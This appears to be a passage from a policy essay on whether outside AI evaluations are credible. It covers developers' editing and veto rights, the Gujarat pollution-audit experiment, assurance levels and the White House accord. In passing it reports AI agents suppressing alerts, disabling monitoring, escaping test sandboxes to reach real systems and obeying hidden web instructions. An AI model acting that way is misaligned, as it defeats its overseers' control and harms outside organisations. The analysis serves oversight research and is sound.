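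The most reassuring outside result came from the four unnamed firms. Their extra access should have made their tests more rigorous, but OpenAI decided what counted as a serious jailbreak. Readers also can't look up the firms' records or ties, so they have even less information for judging the result than when a company relies on a famous evaluator's name.

Both companies sometimes put outside findings at the front of their cards. In the summary for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic mentions AISI's tests of the model's hacking ability alongside five other evaluations. Two developers don't represent the whole industry, and where a company puts a finding is weak evidence of its motives. Nothing cited here shows that either company chose an evaluator or a time limit to get a pass.

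### Rights to edit, approve and veto

Agreements between developers and evaluators are better evidence of what companies can hide. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR noted that its other published reports had not needed such approval.

Anthropic had even more control over METR's October 2026 review of its work on misalignment risk, because it could veto publication. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed this. They made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, but wrote that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions stayed the same. A company with a veto can allow only favourable reviews to be published, and outsiders can't count the ones it blocks. One published review is therefore weak evidence of how a company generally uses its veto. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to these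 terms before Anthropic announced a new approach to independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

METR had better terms for its next review of an Anthropic risk report, which it published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

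METR reached this unfavourable conclusion after seeing a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. Its ten-day evaluation of Mythos 5.1 had produced no finding as unfavourable to Anthropic. Deeper access could explain the difference, but the two exercises also covered different questions. The finding came more than two months after the risk report, when many of the report's readers had probably stopped paying attention.

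### Who gets the chance to earn a reputation

Developers also influence which evaluators can become well known. An evaluator needs access to important models to build a track record, and developers have little reason to give access to an unknown one. The few evaluators that are already well known therefore become more valuable to companies and harder to replace.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines how control over models, computing power and funding affects evaluators, using documents from twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the international network of government institutes. African researchers often supplied data, language skills and tasks, while outside institutions controlled the computing and overall design. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute, the only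 African member, progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model.

In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests but depended on others to run them had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can choose its targets and keep testing without a provider's approval. Their documents also can't show whether Kenya's institute could have run the tests by itself.

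The study is more useful for distinguishing evaluators' participation from their control over the evaluation. A developer could invite ten new evaluators and still decide what they tested, how long they had and what they published. Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as under an evaluator's control, but a provider's credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, the weak point in METR's independence is its free use of developers' models rather than its donations.

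### Why a company might choose a demanding evaluator

Some readers do study the methods. cheema complained that confusing wording and incomplete results in the Mythos 5.2 card made it hard to tell how often the model had recognised that it was being tested. A company that expects this kind of criticism has a reason to describe its tests properly. Business customers may have a stronger reason to care, because an AI agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page could leak their data or spend their money. Gray Swan's results for Astra help them judge that risk, but nobody appears to have measured how often customers read such results before buying.

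Car crash testing offers a hopeful comparison for AI evaluation. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings since 1997, and manufacturers take part voluntarily because a strong rating is valuable. However, AI developers can often choose an easier test, while carmakers can't earn the same stars that way because Euro NCAP's tests are standardised.

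Misleading readers about one release can make them doubt later ones. In the earlier calculation, a company that lets readers mistake a shallow test for a deep one gains 24 percentage points of belief (91% instead of 67%). If readers find out and then assume its evaluators usually hide failures (*r* = 0.3), a pass on a deep test will earn only 67% instead of 91%, so the company loses 24 points on each later release. If it expects ten more releases before readers forget, the deception loses more belief than it gains, on average, when the chance of exposure is above 10%. Anthropic released at least four models between June and November 2026, so ten releases might take only a year or two. A company that badly needs its next launch to succeed might take the risk anyway.

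Admitting faults can also make a company more credible. OpenAI wrote in the overview of the Astra card that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Both admissions go against the company's interest, so readers can believe them without trusting the company much. The companies may also hope that these admissions will lead readers to believe their more favourable statements, which readers have less reason to take on trust.

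### California's suit against OpenAI

A company that overstates its safety can also end up in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, and the suit relies partly on the company's safety statements. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly misled users and the public by assuring them that it had appropriate safeguards, including robust monitoring and secure sandboxes (isolated environments for testing). He is suing under the state's unfair competition law and also claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance. The nuisance claim depends less on OpenAI's statements than on its alleged decision to test dangerous models in an environment they could escape from.

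Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. If he wins, companies will have more reason to check their assurances before publishing them. But the assurances he describes at the start of the complaint are about OpenAI's own safeguards rather than an outside evaluator's verdict. A company that writes that METR's findings were "consistent with" its assessment is harder to sue because the statement is true, although California's unfair competition law can also cover true statements that are likely to mislead.

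The suit could discourage candour too. Boone writes that Bonta cited OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the complaint, Bonta also uses OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have said less, but that is legally risky too, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of these incidents.

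OpenAI used outside evaluators in its own defence when it responded to the suit. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He listed publishing detailed technical and independent reports among the steps OpenAI had taken since the attack. The independent reports presumably include METR's. OpenAI can fairly claim credit for letting outsiders in, but METR's report did not cover the company's safeguards or planned repairs, so it did not find that the safeguards were now adequate.

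### Companies need the findings too

Defenders of the developers can reply that companies hire good evaluators mainly because they need to know what is wrong with their models. OpenAI, for example, gave SecureBio a version of Astra trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, which makes dangerous abilities easier to find. It also asked its jailbreak testers to submit records of their attacks so it could reproduce and fix the problems. A company that wanted only a favourable verdict would have little reason to do either.

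A careless evaluation can also cause harm directly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three incidents in which its models had reached other organisations' real systems. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI noted in September that Irregular had reported testing Astra without public internet access. Developers therefore have a practical reason to want competent evaluators, whatever the public thinks of them.

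A company that needs the findings should want long access, a broad scope and an early start. It has much less need for a veto over publication, because it learns the same amount whether or not the report is published. Apollo's three days of access don't fit either a search for problems or a plan to impress careful readers, and may simply reflect the launch schedule.

A company can also do its most informative testing in private and leave the public with weaker evidence. According to Transformer, OpenAI said its own external testing had confirmed that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI had not been able to check this, so even if OpenAI knew all it needed to about the safeguards, everyone else had to rely on its account.

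## Can rules make an evaluator's reputation depend on the quality of its work?

AI companies can gain from a respected evaluator's name even if the evaluator had little time or freedom. Rules could change this by altering who chooses evaluators, who pays them and who checks their work. The strongest evidence that such rules can work comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

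Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution control board a yearly audit by an outside firm. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards, including some that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed qualified staff and a certificate that the board renewed every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they could lose the certificate for a false report. Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

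*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the board on 473 plants. They moved about half of the plants, chosen at random, to a new system in which the researchers randomly assigned each plant's auditor instead of letting the plant choose. A central fund paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, and staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of their readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

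Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and most of their readings were just below it. The colleges found 59% above the limit. The table covers all the pollutants. Its last two rows are calculated from the paper's results, assuming that auditors never reported a violation that wasn't there.

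| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading was within the limit if the auditor said so | 66% | 92% |

The last row is very close to the earlier invented example, in which a pass on a strong test raised belief to 67% if the evaluator usually hid failures and to 91% if it nearly always reported them.

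Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. Anyone who judged the reports by the firm's name would have missed this large difference in honesty.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. This estimate depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

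Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest reports about AI models may likewise do little to change developers' behaviour unless developers face consequences for bad results.

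### Which changes made the difference?

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, but they have weaker evidence on two of them. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend and to the old system. This suggests that the bonus helped, although something else could have changed at the same time. Repeat readings may also have helped, because towards the end of the experiment, auditors working under the old system became more accurate after colleges had checked one of their plants.

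The experiment has no comparable evidence on random assignment or the central fund, but the changes probably depended on one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid less than an audit costs, they would have to skip measurements. A rule that adopted only one of these changes for AI evaluators might therefore achieve much less than all of them did together.

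The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, the board adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could weaken over the longer term, for instance if the people doing the checks began to collude with the auditors.

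### What a good name was worth

Some auditors were honest even under the old system, in which plants hired their own auditors. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 firms hired this way. Some showed no clear bias, while the worst reported pollution 1.5 standard deviations too low. Firms at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged an estimated 12% more per audit than firms at the 25th, but with so few firms this difference could be chance. Plants audited by the more accurate firms also received an estimated 22% fewer costly penalties.

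Their explanation is that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the board that they were clean. The head of the board said the board could tell good auditors from bad ones. A reputation for quality can therefore survive in a bad market if at least one powerful reader can recognise quality and acts on it. In AI, that reader could be a government institute or a large business customer.

But plants with more accurate auditors had fewer penalties even when the researchers assigned the auditors at random, so the plants could not have been signalling through their choice of auditor. An accurate auditor should expose more violations. The board may have been lenient because it respected the auditor's name. If so, even a deserved reputation made the board less careful. The sample is too small to be sure.

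### Could someone check AI evaluators in the same way?

Engineering colleges could repeat an auditor's work because they measured the same chemicals in the same places as the auditor, usually within a couple of weeks. A second team could rerun some of an AI evaluator's tests, but only if the developer kept the same model and safeguards available. METR, for example, could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack. A rule on repeat testing would therefore have to require developers to preserve the model and safeguards that the evaluator tested.

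A rerun can show whether an evaluator reported its scores honestly, but both teams could miss the same hazard. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman that would help with this, in which a monitor's employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, an overseer could give evaluators models with planted faults, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage code. The share of faults they found would give a direct estimate of *d*, the chance that a test catches an unsafe model.

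The share of planted faults an evaluator finds would be a rough estimate of its detection rate. An evaluator that found nine out of ten could have a true rate as low as about 55%, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The estimate would still be more informative than the evaluator's fame or the number of days it spent on the test.

AI evaluators also write far fewer reports than pollution auditors. If each report had a 20% chance of being checked, someone who falsified ten reports would have an 89% chance of facing at least one check, but someone who falsified three would have only a 49% chance. An overseer of AI evaluators would probably need to check most reports on important models.

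Random assignment would be even harder, because few organisations can test an advanced AI model well, whereas more than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year. A specialist in biological risks also can't simply take over a test of hacking ability. The overseer could choose at random among the qualified specialists for each hazard, or at least stop the developer from rejecting the overseer's choice. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client, as they probably would with AI companies.

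### Making rigour visible

Most readers will never see the results of such checks, so they need a short description of how thorough an evaluation was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to provide one. The levels differ as follows.

| Level | Length | Auditor's access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | Run its own tests for dangerous abilities and interview key staff |
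| 2 | At least several months | Parts of the model's internals, samples of training logs, unredacted safety documents, staff across the company | Repeat some of the company's tests, look for hidden abilities, and check that customers get the model it audited |
| 3 | Several years | Full internals of every model | Investigate anything that seems concerning |
| 4 | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Look for deliberate deception by the company |

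Auditors at levels 1 and 2 can find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. In January 2026 the authors thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would become so by about mid-2026. By their scale, Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra were too short for a typical level 1 audit, and METR's ten working days with Mythos 5.1 were probably slightly too short.

The higher levels also cover more of the company, because an auditor can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture. A company might let the auditor examine its best-behaved product while its staff use a riskier model internally. Or it might protect its public service well but store the model's files carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Even a correct finding can go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically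 when those conditions no longer hold.

Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that sell assurance, including the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Others work for evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR. They know the subject well, but some of their employers would gain business if companies had to buy audits. The authors took part as individuals and did not necessarily endorse every claim.

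### Would a level become another name that people trust?

A "level 3" audit label would probably be as easy to misread as the "breakthrough" label on a drug. The level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusions, and those could be that the company's safeguards are terrible. Many people would probably take it to mean that the model is safer than one with a level 1 audit. A label that gave both the level and the verdict would be harder to misunderstand.

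The levels also mostly describe what goes into an audit, such as months of work and access to documents. Two auditors with the same access could differ greatly in skill, and a slow auditor could earn a higher level than a better but quicker one. The levels would reflect skill better if they included the auditor's record of finding planted faults.

Still, a label that people trust without reading the report can be useful if somebody makes sure it is usually correct. In the earlier calculation, readers who trusted the evaluator but couldn't tell a weak test from a strong one were 77% confident in a model after a pass. A perfectly accurate label would raise this to 91% for a strong test and lower it to 67% for a weak one. Suppose instead that half of all tests are strong and all of these get the "strong" label, but a quarter of the tests with the label are weak. A pass with the label should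 then raise confidence to 83%, while a pass without it still gives 67%. The label now adds 16 percentage points of confidence instead of 24, but a company still has a reason to pay for a strong test if it can't count on getting the label with a weak one.

Experts need more than a label, and would benefit from a standard form in every report that listed the model version, the safeguards in place, the length and type of access, any untested hazards, who paid for the evaluation, and whether the developer could edit or block the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for audit reports, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Publishing the contract terms would take little effort, reveal no secrets about the model, and help readers estimate *r*, the chance that a bad result reaches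 them. METR already discloses many of its terms, but readers can't compare evaluators unless others do the same.

Governments can be less open than METR about the terms of their evaluations. In September 2026 a group of organisations asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The benchmarks developed under his June order are classified, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for test questions that could help hackers, but much less for the rules on who gets access and for how long.

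### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release the most advanced models should have four layers of control. First, the company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

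The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". The officials who oversee it have no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in early December to hire their auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so they may hire auditors before those standards exist.

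Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that assesses controls it helped to design. A similar conflict was possible in Gujarat, where audit firms also sold environmental advice to plants, and the average consulting fee was higher than the average audit fee. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from the stricter qualifications she recommends, but anyone can check whether the accord contains these definitions.

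Another difference is that the auditors in Gujarat measured the pollution itself, while the accord's auditors assess whether a company's controls are working, which need not include testing the model for dangerous abilities. An audit could find that a company had followed its procedures even if those procedures would miss an important hazard.

### Who picks, pays and checks?

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, leaves a similar gap. It requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. The law may not last, because the White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), another machine-written summary.

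The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company that wants to avoid scrutiny a reason not to look hard for an evaluator.

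| Rule or proposal | Who picks the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who decides if it is qualified? | Who checks its work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Pollution board | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Pollution board | Engineering colleges |
| White House accord | The company | Probably the company | The company | Nobody specified |
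| California's SB 53 | The company, if it uses one | Not specified | The company | Nobody specified |
| EU code of practice | The company | Probably the company | The company, using the code's criteria | No routine check, but EU officials can test models themselves |
| Brundage and colleagues | The company, on standard terms | They want alternatives to payment by the company | An accreditation programme | An "auditor of auditors" |

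Only Brundage and colleagues' proposal includes a body whose main job is to check evaluators. It is modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that the US Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. It did not stop companies from paying their own auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress rejected the proposal. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

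The new system in Gujarat shows that another arrangement is possible. AI companies could pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing, and an overseer could use it to pay evaluators enough to cover a proper test. The companies would still bear the cost but couldn't withdraw the money after a bad report. Evaluators like METR, which refuses company money, would also need the fund to guarantee them access to models.

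### Public or private evaluators?

A government could also do the testing itself. Its evaluators have no client to lose, can handle classified information and, if the law allows, can demand access. But AISI can't compel companies to provide access, and neither can the US government under the June order. Earlier drafts of the order asked for 90 days of access before release instead of 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Government evaluators can also lose access or credibility for political reasons, as AISI nearly did in September.

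Private evaluators can usually pay more and hire faster, and a scandal at one need not discredit the rest. Brundage and colleagues favour private evaluators partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments to have enough expertise and move quickly enough. The main argument against private evaluators is that they need clients or access, and the old system in Gujarat is an extreme example of the problems that dependence can cause.

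Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at nine auditing systems in other industries and recommended dividing AI auditing between public bodies and private firms. Public bodies would be directly involved in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, because the stakes are high and the information is sensitive. Private firms, under public oversight, could test models from the outside and audit companies' security and governance. They thought public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 50.

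The new system in Gujarat was also a mixture, in which private firms did the audits, colleges checked them, and a public board could act on the results. With this division, a lenient auditor has to get past someone with different interests. It works less well if the overseer also depends on the industry. Under the White House accord, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards for AI safety, so they could end up setting the standards for their own auditors.

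### The risk of fixing the wrong standard

Nobody yet knows how to test AI models very well, which is a problem for accreditation that independence can't solve. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. If an accreditor approved a list of methods now, evaluators might keep using them after models had learned to recognise the tests, because they could lose their licence for using an unapproved method. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise or fall behind changes in the industry.

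Strict requirements could also keep out new evaluators. A start-up with a better way to detect deception may not be able to afford a long application, while a large accounting firm can. Desai raises a similar concern about small AI developers, who might not be able to afford a full audit. One solution would be to match the requirements to the risk, so that a small company with a weak model needed only a brief check.

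An accreditor could test evaluators every few months on new planted faults and let them choose how to look for the faults, so that it wouldn't have to approve particular methods. This would reward a new method as soon as it found more faults than the old ones. But the accreditor would need people who could design realistic faults, and many of them already work for the developers and evaluators it would oversee.
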